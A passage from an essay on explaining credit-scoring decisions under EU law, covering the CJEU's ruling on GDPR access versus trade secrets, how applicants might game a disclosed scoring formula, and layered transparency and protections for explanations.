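In the second part of its 2025 ruling, the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket exclusion. The judges accepted that the right to data protection is not absolute and that access should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets. But under the GDPR's recitals, the result should not be "a refusal to provide all information". The competing interests must be weighed case by case, and a member state cannot settle the outcome in advance.

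The company must therefore show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. A court can order full or partial disclosure, but only as much as the applicant needs for an effective legal remedy. The company can still argue for secrecy, but it no longer makes the final decision.

For complex models, the conflict between explanation and trade secrecy is smaller than it looks, because the CJEU did not require controllers to hand over their formulas. A lender with a neural network can explain a refusal without revealing its weights. For the three-feature scorer, a good explanation would reveal almost the whole formula, but its owner might struggle to show that the formula is a trade secret. EU law treats information as a trade secret only if people in the field cannot readily obtain it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps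 to protect it.

If the authority examines the formula and tells the applicant only that it found nothing wrong, the applicant has an independent opinion, which is better than the lender's word. They can still check their own data, which is a separate right. But they do not know what to change before applying again, and they cannot argue that the rule makes no sense in their circumstances. The authority may not know about a new job contract or a bank's technical fault unless the applicant realises that it matters.

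The reviewer can also be wrong. Vienna's city council, for example, accepted Dun & Bradstreet's explanation even though the credit agency had provided no further information since losing in court. Staff of data protection authorities also have a duty of professional secrecy, which limits what they can tell other applicants about a fault they find.

The EU's trade secrets directive offers a possible compromise. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, a court can limit access to documents to a few people, who must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Everyone who sees the documents must keep them confidential. The CJEU quoted this rule as background but did not apply it to requests for explanations. A similar rule for credit refusals would let an applicant and a lawyer examine the formula, though it would help only people willing to go to court.

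### Gaming the score

Gaming a model means changing its inputs without changing what it is supposed to predict. The refused applicant could falsely claim to have lived at the address for three years. The score would rise to 6, but the chance of repayment would stay the same. Actually earning €1,000 more a month would also raise the score to 6, but it would make the loan easier to repay, so the lender should welcome that kind of response to an explanation.

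An applicant can game a credit score without lying, for example by staying at the same address for two more years just to gain 2 points. If a long stay is correlated with reliable repayment but does not cause it, the lender gains nothing, and the applicant may have turned down a better job elsewhere.

A small calculation shows how disclosure can reduce accuracy. Suppose 100 applicants truly score 4, of whom 40 would repay, and another 100 truly score 6, of whom 90 would repay. If the lender approves only the second group, it is right about 60 + 90 = 150 people, or 75%. It then publishes the formula, and half of each group add two false years at their address:

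- If the threshold stays at 6, the lender also approves 50 people who truly score 4, and its accuracy falls to 70%.
- If the lender raises the threshold to 8, it refuses the 50 honest people who score 6, and its accuracy falls to 55%.

In general, no rule applied to the altered scores can be more accurate than the best rule for the true scores, as long as people with the same true score are equally likely to cheat whether or not they would repay. A lender that knew the true scores could match the accuracy of any rule for altered scores by adding the same false years at random and then applying that rule.

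Accuracy doesn't have to fall, however. If everyone added exactly two years, raising the threshold to 8 would restore the original decisions, although it would put any applicant who stayed honest at a disadvantage. And if people respond by improving their real finances, the lender gets more borrowers who repay.

Keeping the rule secret also has drawbacks. Loan brokers, former employees and people with the means to apply repeatedly may work it out anyway, which gives them an advantage over a newcomer who has to guess. An honest applicant may also guess wrong and, for example, move house for a better-paid job without knowing that the move could lead the lender to refuse the loan.

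How much gaming explanations cause in practice is an empirical question. Milli and colleagues mention the danger, but their experiments measure model copying. FICO has published how much each broad category counts towards its credit score, and lenders still use the score, so disclosure at that level does not seem to make scoring useless. A lender that wants to disclose less should have to show which feature people could fake and why the lender cannot verify it. Lenders can, for example, use tenancy records to confirm an address and payslips to confirm an income. The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection and tax audits, where the targets are already trying to avoid being caught.

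### Telling different people different amounts

The layered transparency that Nannini describes can reduce all three risks, as long as the applicant's layer still contains the real reasons. The lender could give the applicant the facts it used and several changes that would have led to approval, but no training records or raw gradients. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine the full model and the loan records, and publish error rates for different groups. The trusted intermediary that Bauer and colleagues propose could do some of this work for many lenders.

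Letting applicants test the model requires more care. If the refused applicant asked separately about €1,000 more income, no missed payment and one more year at the address, scores of 6, 7 and 5 would reveal every weight. If the lender answered only "approved", "approved" and "refused", the applicant would still learn which changes were enough, but a competitor would learn much less. Limiting the number of questions also helps, though Oksuz and colleagues warn that an attacker can spread questions across many identities.

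Lenders also need to protect explanations after sending them, because a stored report can reveal an applicant's income to anyone who steals it. Oksuz and colleagues recommend access controls, encryption, limits on how long companies keep the reports, and logs of who opened them. These measures do not make the explanation less informative to the applicant.

A lender can also prove cryptographically that it applied a secret rule consistently, but someone with access to the rule would still have to judge whether it was reasonable. This confidential review works only if the reviewer is competent, independent of the lender, and able to require the lender to change a decision.
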